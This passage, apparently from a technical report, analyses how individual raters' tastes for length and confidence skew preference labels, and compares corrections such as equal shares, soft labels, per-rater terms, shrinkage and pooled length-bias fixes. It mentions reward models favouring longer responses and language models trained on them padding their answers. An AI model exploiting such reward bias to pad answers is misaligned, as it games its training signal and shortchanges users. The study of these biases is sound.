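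The best models chose correctly more than 99% of the time when the description contained only the relevant preferences, but less than 75% of the time when it contained the user's full profile of values and style preferences. The models could follow a preference for short or confident answers but were less reliable at identifying which of a person's many preferences applied.

*EvalueSteer* therefore supports keeping the differences between raters if the reward model has information about whose preferences to follow. An ordinary reward model lacks this information, so training it on the mixed pool's uncorrected labels gives every user the same average length weight, which matches nobody's taste. To keep the differences, developers would have to record who made each choice and give the reward model some information about the user.

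The argument also depends on whom the rater was judging for. Community Alignment raters usually wrote their own prompts and gave their own opinion, so their length weights are reasonable evidence of what they like to receive. The clinicians studied by Elhassan and colleagues judged medical answers as professionals. A patient may need a long explanation that a clinician would find tedious. If two clinicians disagree about how much detail the same patient needs, they can't settle it by appealing to personal taste, because they disagree about the patient.

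Paid raters who give their personal opinions still differ from users, because they may read dozens of answers in a session and have no use for any of them. They may prefer short answers because these let them finish sooner, or long ones because length can look thorough to someone who will never act on the answer. Either effect could create a stable length weight that the same person would not have when using a chatbot at home. Developers could check this by comparing raters' paid choices with their choices in ordinary use.

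Preferences about confidence need more caution than preferences about length, because a user can see that an answer is too short and ask for more, but may not notice that a confident answer is wrong. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive responses. For a user who likes confident answers, a reward model could reasonably favour direct wording when the answer is well supported, but it should not reward leaving out a warranted warning.

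Movva and colleagues found that users of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Those votes may accurately record what the users wanted, but whether a reward model should learn from them also depends on how those preferences affect other people.

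## Correcting labels before a reward model is trained

If developers do not want a reward model to learn the tastes of whoever did most of the labelling, they can change which raters contribute and how much, alter the labels, or account for each rater's taste during training. All three approaches require a record of which rater made each choice.

### What removing departures achieves

Suppose 50 raters have a length weight of 0.8 logits per 100 words and another 50 ignore length. The raters who favour length label 160 pairs each and the others label 40 each, so those who favour length supply 80% of the 10,000 labels. The two responses in every pair are equally good and differ in length by 100 words. A reward model trained on these labels learns a length weight of roughly 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.64 logits per 100 words.

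The average rater has a weight of 0.4. Raters who favour length depart from it by +0.4, and those who ignore length depart from it by −0.4. Subtracting each rater's departure leaves everyone with a weight of 0.4, so the uneven workload no longer matters. The weight stays above 0 because the average rater favours length. If all 100 raters had a weight of 0.8, every departure would be 0 and the correction would change nothing.

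The choice of average matters because subtracting each rater's departure from the pooled weight of 0.64 leaves every rater with a weight of 0.64, the same pooled weight as before the correction. A random-slope model would give an average of about 0.46 here. This is closer to the average rater's weight, but raters with more labels still have more influence on it because the model can estimate their weights more precisely.

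To reach any other value, developers need a reference weight, which is the length weight they want the corrected labels to reflect. It has to come from outside the labels. If it is 0, for example, they would subtract 0.8 from the length weights of the raters who favour length and leave the other raters' weights unchanged.

### Retraining or excluding raters

Retraining a flagged rater needs no statistical model beyond the test that flagged them, but it affects only future labels and may not work. *An Empirical Study for the Statistical Adjustment of Rater Bias* (İlhan, 2019) cites several studies in which raters remained biased after training. In one, three trained raters marked the Japanese writing of 234 students and still showed significant interactions with particular students and criteria. In another, seven raters of mathematics answers kept some of their bias despite training and a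 scoring guide. Retraining can also overcorrect, since raters who are told they reward length too much may start rejecting long responses even when they are better.

Excluding flagged raters is quicker, but it can make the problem worse. In the example, the pooled weight of 0.64 is close to the 0.8 of the raters who favour length, who did most of the labelling, so a test against the pooled model at the 5% level would flag about half of the raters who ignore length and only about 15% of those who favour it. If every rater had labelled enough pairs for the test to flag all those who ignore length, and the developers excluded only them, the weight in the data would rise to 0.8.

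The method still fails here if it measures each rater's departure from the average, because all 100 raters depart from it by 0.4. Excluding everyone who favours length would bring the weight on length to 0, but it would also discard 80% of the labels, along with whatever else those raters know. If they include most of the doctors in the pool, the reward model would lose their medical judgement. Exclusion makes more sense for raters who choose at random, because their labels contain little useful information.

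### Giving raters equal shares

Developers can instead keep every label but change how much each one counts. If each label from a rater who ignores length counts four times as much as one from a rater who favours it, the two halves of the pool have equal influence and the weight on length falls to about 0.4. Developers don't have to estimate any rater's taste to do this, and it also evens out raters' influence on formatting, tone and features that nobody has measured.

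These weights reduce precision somewhat, making the 10,000 labels about as informative as 6,400 equally weighted ones. The loss grows when workloads are more uneven, and a careless rater who labelled five pairs would have as much influence as a careful one who labelled 500. Developers can limit these problems by capping the weight of a single label, but capping the number of labels per rater before collection starts is simpler.

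Shares that are equal overall may still be unequal within a subject such as medicine. Developers would have to balance them within each type of prompt, which works only if each type has raters of both kinds.

### Recomputing labels at a reference weight

An ordinary preference label is hard: it records that the rater chose A, with no room for doubt. Developers can replace it with a probability, t, that a rater with the reference weight v would have chosen A:

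log(t / (1 − t)) = [q(A) − q(B)] + v × [x(A) − x(B)]

As before, q is the quality of a response and x is its length in hundreds of words. The loss for the pair becomes −t × log P(A over B) − (1 − t) × log P(B over A), which is smallest when the reward model's P(A over B) equals t.

For example, suppose A is 200 words longer than B but slightly worse (a quality difference of −0.5 logits). A rater with a length weight of 0.8 per 100 words has log-odds of −0.5 + 1.6 = 1.1 and picks A 75% of the time. At a reference weight of 0.4 the probability is 57%, and at 0 it is 38%. A hard label in favour of A would become 0.57 or 0.38, depending on the reference weight.

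The calculation needs the difference in quality between the two responses in each pair. When only one rater saw the pair, a model has to estimate that difference, and the new label then reflects the model more than the rater. If the model uses only a few features of the text, the reward model will learn little beyond those features.

It is possible to avoid this by keeping the hard labels and changing how much each one counts. For a rater whose own length weight is w(j), let

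g = (w(j) − v) × (difference in length)

Each choice of the longer response then gets a weight of exp(−g/2), and each choice of the shorter one gets a weight of exp(g/2). This divides the odds of choosing the longer response by exp(g), which is exactly the excess caused by the rater's taste, so the calculation doesn't require the quality difference. In the example with v = 0, g is 1.6, so a choice of A gets a weight of 0.45 and a choice of B gets a weight of 2.23.

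This method still depends on a good estimate of w(j), which has to separate the rater's taste for length from attention to quality. It also becomes unstable when lengths differ a lot. For a difference of 500 words, a choice of the shorter response would count 7.4 times and a choice of the longer one 0.14 times, so one mistake by the rater could outweigh dozens of ordinary labels.

### Rater weights in the reward model's likelihood

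Developers can also leave the labels alone and give each rater a term of their own during training:

log-odds = [r(A) − r(B)] + d(j) × [x(A) − x(B)]

The network learns r while the training procedure estimates the departures d(j). After training, the developers discard the departures and score new responses with r alone. This way, a rater's unusual taste explains part of that rater's choices without affecting the scores.

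A reward model can infer a response's length from its text, so a length weight common to all raters could end up in either r or the departures. Penalising the sum of the squared departures puts the common weight in r, because the sum is smallest when the departures average zero. In the example, this gives r a length weight of about 0.4. The penalty must count each rater once, because if the software adds it for every label in a training batch, raters with more labels count more and the weight in r moves back towards 0.64.

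Developers who have a reference weight can apply it by adding a fixed term for length to every rater's log-odds. If the raters' average weight is 0.4 and the reference weight is 0, the term is 0.4 per 100 words. This term accounts for the raters' shared preference for length, so training does not push r to learn it.

This method corrects only for the features that developers list. It can also remove too much. For example, if a specialist rewards long answers because they are more complete, the correction can remove part of that expert judgement.

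Developers who want to serve individual users could keep each rater's departures from the average preference when scoring responses. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) compares eight personalisation methods on three datasets. A separate reward model for each person was a strong baseline, and methods that also learned from other people's choices improved on it by up to 6%.

### Shrinkage

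All the corrections that use individual length weights have to estimate them, and with few labels the estimates are mostly noise. Subtracting a noisy departure from a rater's choices can add more error than it removes. Shrinkage reduces this problem by pulling each estimate towards the average, and it pulls harder on less certain estimates:

corrected estimate = ω × (rater's own estimate) + (1 − ω) × (average)

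ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the true variance of the weights between raters, and V is the squared standard error of this rater's estimate. A rater with thousands of labels has a V near zero and an ω near 1, so the estimate barely changes. For a rater with no labels, ω is 0 and the estimate is the average.

In the example, τ is 0.4, so τ² is 0.16. A rater who ignores length has labelled 40 pairs, which gives a V of 0.1 and an ω of 0.62. For raters with this many labels, the typical error is 0.32 logits with their own estimates, 0.40 with the average weight for everyone, and 0.25 with the shrunk estimates.

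The true variance, τ², is also unknown. As with the examiners, analysts estimate it by subtracting the average V from the variance of the raters' own estimates, and they set any negative result to zero. Using the data to decide how far to shrink is called empirical Bayes. If the raters' estimates vary no more than they would by chance, the estimate of τ² is zero and every rater gets the average weight.

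Shrinkage makes the correction smaller, so part of each rater's departure remains in the labels. With 160 labels from each rater who favours length and 40 from each who ignores it, subtracting the shrunk departures would leave a weight on length of about 0.47 in the data instead of 0.4. The correction also works worst for raters with unusual tastes and few labels, because shrinkage moves their estimates furthest from the truth.

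### A test with planted bias

İlhan tested whether a many-facet Rasch analysis can undo a known bias. Three teachers marked 95 students' answers to six mathematics questions on a scale from 0 to 3. İlhan removed two students whom one of the teachers had marked too leniently, which left 93 students and no apparent bias. He then planted a bias in 20 of the 279 teacher-student pairs by raising one teacher's marks for ten students and a second teacher's marks for ten others. He added one mark on some questions and two on others.

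Finally, İlhan added an adjustment for those 20 combinations to the model and estimated everything again.

| Data | Average ability (logits) | Correlation with the original abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.55 | – |
| With planted bias | −0.36 | 0.896 |
| After adjustment | −0.56 | 0.996 |

The adjustment corrected most of the distortion from the bias, but less completely for extreme cases. The inflated marks raised one of the weakest students from −3.15 to −1.07, and the adjustment brought that student back only to −2.78.

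The test was easier than a real correction would be. İlhan knew which combinations were biased and adjusted only those, so the result shows how well the adjustment works after perfect detection. The model could also estimate each student's ability from two other teachers' fair marks. If only one person judged a pair of responses, there are no other labels for that pair to use in this way. İlhan recommends statistical adjustment to support rater training and blind marking, not replace them.

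### PEBS and the use of the rating scale

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied shrinkage to individual raters in PRISM. PEBS stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. It starts from a reward model trained on everyone's choices and fits a line for each rater that turns the model's score r into that person's rating:

rating = a(j) × r + b(j) + error

The slope a(j) is how many points a person's rating rises for each unit of reward, and the offset b(j) is their rating when the reward is zero. PEBS shrinks both towards the averages for all raters. This adjusts for how each rater uses the scale, but not for how much weight they give to particular features. If a rater who loves long answers and one who dislikes them had the same slope and offset, as they could, PEBS would predict the same ratings for both.

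Raj tested PEBS on 1,394 raters by fitting the lines to four-fifths of each person's ratings and predicting the rest. The prediction error is a root mean square, in points on the rating scale.

| Calibration | Error | Change from one shared line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One line shared by all raters | 25.52 | – |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Separate lines with shrinkage (PEBS) | 23.33 | −8.58% |

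The gain of 8.58% partly depends on access to other ratings from the same conversation. When Raj held out whole conversations, it fell to 5.88%, while a rival method that groups raters by learned types gained 8.13%. PEBS reduced the error for 71.9% of raters and increased it for the rest. It needed about five ratings from a person to beat the shared line, whereas separate lines without shrinkage needed about 20 to match it.

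Most of the improvement came from shrinking the offsets, which alone reduced the error by 7.46%, compared with 0.74% for shrinking only the slopes. An offset is a form of severity, so it cancels when a rater chooses between two responses. A positive slope also cannot change which response scores higher, so the accuracy of predicted choices was 68.34% both with and without PEBS. The 8.58% improvement therefore matters little to a developer who has only pairwise labels.

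Raj also used PEBS to relabel the PRISM pairs and trained language models on the new labels. Accuracy on the choices of people whose data was not used in training rose by 12.9 percentage points for a Mistral model and 8.8 for a Llama model. These gains look much more relevant to preference labels, but their source is unclear. If the same rater judged both responses in a pair, a positive slope keeps them in the order the shared reward model gave them. The new labels may therefore have worked better simply because a reward model's choices are more consistent than individual people's, in which case calibrating each rater would have contributed little.

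The same method could correct feature weights if the analyst added a length term, d(j) × x, to each line and shrank d(j) as well. Unlike an offset, this term could change the predicted order of two responses, although Chen and colleagues' personal weights did not improve the predicted order in PRISM.

### Corrections that ignore who the rater was

Most work on length bias treats the raters as one pool and corrects the reward model. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) does this after training, without new labels. The method predicts each response's score from its length alone, using responses of similar length from a large scored set. It then subtracts the prediction, leaving a measure of how much better or worse the response scored than others of similar length.

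Across 33 reward models, the correction raised accuracy on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with a known better answer, by an average of 3.11 percentage points. A fixed penalty per character raised it by 2.18 points. The correction also reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.29 to 0.02. The same method applied to headings, lists and bold text improved accuracy by 1.86 points. Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

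Huang and colleagues assume that the true quality of responses does not vary with length on average. When longer responses really are better, subtracting the trend in reward with length also removes deserved reward. Their method therefore includes a setting that subtracts only part of the trend.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, build the correction into training. They first train an ordinary reward model, then train a small network to predict its scores from length alone. They then alternate between updating the small network to fit the remaining length bias and updating the reward model. The reward model is trained to match the human choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions.

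With a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on pairs where people had chosen the shorter response rose from 56.9% to 65.7%. On pairs where they had chosen the longer one, it fell from 80.7% to 73.6%. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 70.1% to 69.8%. Some of the loss on the longer-response pairs was to be expected, because a model that scores longer responses higher gets those pairs right without judging quality.

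The small network also showed that reward rose almost linearly with length up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off. A mixture of raters could contribute to such a curve even if each rater's preference were linear in length. In the 80/20 example, the pooled preference is 0.63 logits per 100 words when responses differ by 100 words, but only 0.41 per 100 words when they differ by 500. At a 500-word difference, raters who favour length almost always pick the longer response, while the others still choose it half the time. Zhao and colleagues did not use rater identities, so their results cannot show whether this happened in their data.

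Counterfactual augmentation adds new training pairs. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) took 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was the longer one and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the responses, changing either the length or the meaning while keeping the other the same. If a reward model scored the longer response higher in the original pair but scored the other response higher once the lengths matched, they added the matched pair to the training data with that other response labelled as preferred. By this test, 47% of the pairs showed length bias.

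The resulting reward model was right about half the time on pairs where people had preferred a much shorter response, up from a quarter, which is a large improvement but still no better than guessing. Its average on RewardBench rose from 48.6% to 50.6%, also close to chance. Kim and colleagues had discarded the human labels at the start and used a 3-billion-parameter reward model to choose the better response, so the correction depended on how that model rated content.

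Each of the three studies also trained language models with the corrected rewards, and the table shows one result from each. The length-controlled win rate is the share of comparisons a model wins against a fixed opponent, as judged by another language model, after a statistical adjustment for length.

| Correction | Language model | Win rate before | Win rate after | Change in output length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
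| Post-hoc calibration | Llama-3-8B | 41.8% | 51.4% | −22% |
| Bias fitting | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.6% | 62.2% | −30% |
| Counterfactual pairs | OpenLLaMA-3B | 19.0% | 37.2% | −45% |

The rows can't be used to rank the corrections because the opponents and training methods differ. The length adjustment also favours reward models that give no credit for length. But unadjusted win rates rose too, from 61.7% to 67.3% with bias fitting and from 28.5% to 32.6% with counterfactual pairs, so the adjustment doesn't explain all of the improvement.

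### Choosing the reference weight

Zhao and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both aim for a length weight of zero. This is reasonable if length has no value once content is equal, but Zhao and colleagues themselves question it, partly because some users explicitly ask for longer responses. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, handle such requests by training the reward model to separate a preference for content from an instruction about length.

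The average rater is another possible reference. It weights all raters equally but depends on who is in the pool. If 70 rather than 50 of the 100 raters in the example favoured length, the average would be 0.56.

Experiments that change only one feature of an answer can measure human preferences for that feature independently of the labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared their reward models with how often people preferred a longer, more structured or vaguer version of the same answer. They then added training pairs in which the version with the exaggerated feature was rejected. The average gap between the models' preference rates and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and the share of pairs on which model and majority disagreed fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Matching human judgements need not mean removing all reward for a feature. People in that experiment favoured lists about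 as much as the reward models did, so removing all reward for lists would have moved the models away from human judgements.

A reference from such an experiment applies only to the kind of length the experiment varied. If developers measured a weight of zero for padding and applied it to length in ordinary labels, they would also remove the reward for useful detail. They can reduce this risk by setting separate references for different kinds of prompt, such as summaries and explanations, or by including a measure of completeness in the model.

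### When a rater-level correction could do better

If every rater labels a similar mix of prompts and the target weight is zero, identifying which raters favour a feature may help little. In the example, subtracting 0.64 from everyone's length weight leaves the raters who favour length with 0.16 and those who ignore it with −0.64. These cancel out when weighted by each group's share of the labels, so the reward model ends up with a length weight of about zero, much as it would with a separate correction for each rater.

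The balance fails if raters label different prompts. Suppose the raters who favour length labelled all the medical prompts, and those who ignore it labelled all the coding prompts. After the same correction, the reward model would still reward length in medicine, with a weight of 0.16, and would penalise it in coding, with a weight of −0.64. Developers could fit a separate length trend for each subject without knowing who the raters were. But that would also remove any reward that long medical answers deserve, because the pooled labels can show the same trend whether the raters favour length or the prompts need long answers.

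Knowing who the raters are could help most here. If some people from each half of the pool label both subjects, their disagreements about the same responses show how their tastes differ. Developers can then remove that difference and keep what the raters agree on, including the value of a thorough medical answer. A pooled correction can't separate the two because it uses only the total reward for length. However, a rater-level correction leaves in place any reward for padding that all raters share. Developers may need both, with the pooled correction applied to whatever the reference weight rules out.

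The advantage also depends on having enough labels per rater. With six conversations per rater, as in PRISM, shrinkage would pull most length weights close to the average, and the correction would have little effect. If all raters in a pool have the same taste, estimating individual weights can only add noise. Equal shares would be safer in both cases because they need no individual estimates.

None of these papers compares a rater-level correction for length with a pooled one. Raj compares individual and shared calibration of the rating scale, and the studies of length bias do not use rater identities. A fair comparison would train reward models on the same labels, one with equal shares, one with a pooled correction and one with a rater-level correction, all aimed at the same reference weight. It would need a dataset with many labels per rater, such as Community Alignment.

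The comparison should also include the language models trained with each reward model. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) found that accuracy in ranking responses poorly predicted how well a personalised reward model steers a language model's writing. According to Raj, the paper's rank correlations between the two were only 0.08 to 0.31. A label correction that slightly improves predictions of held-out choices could therefore still produce a language model that pads its answers.
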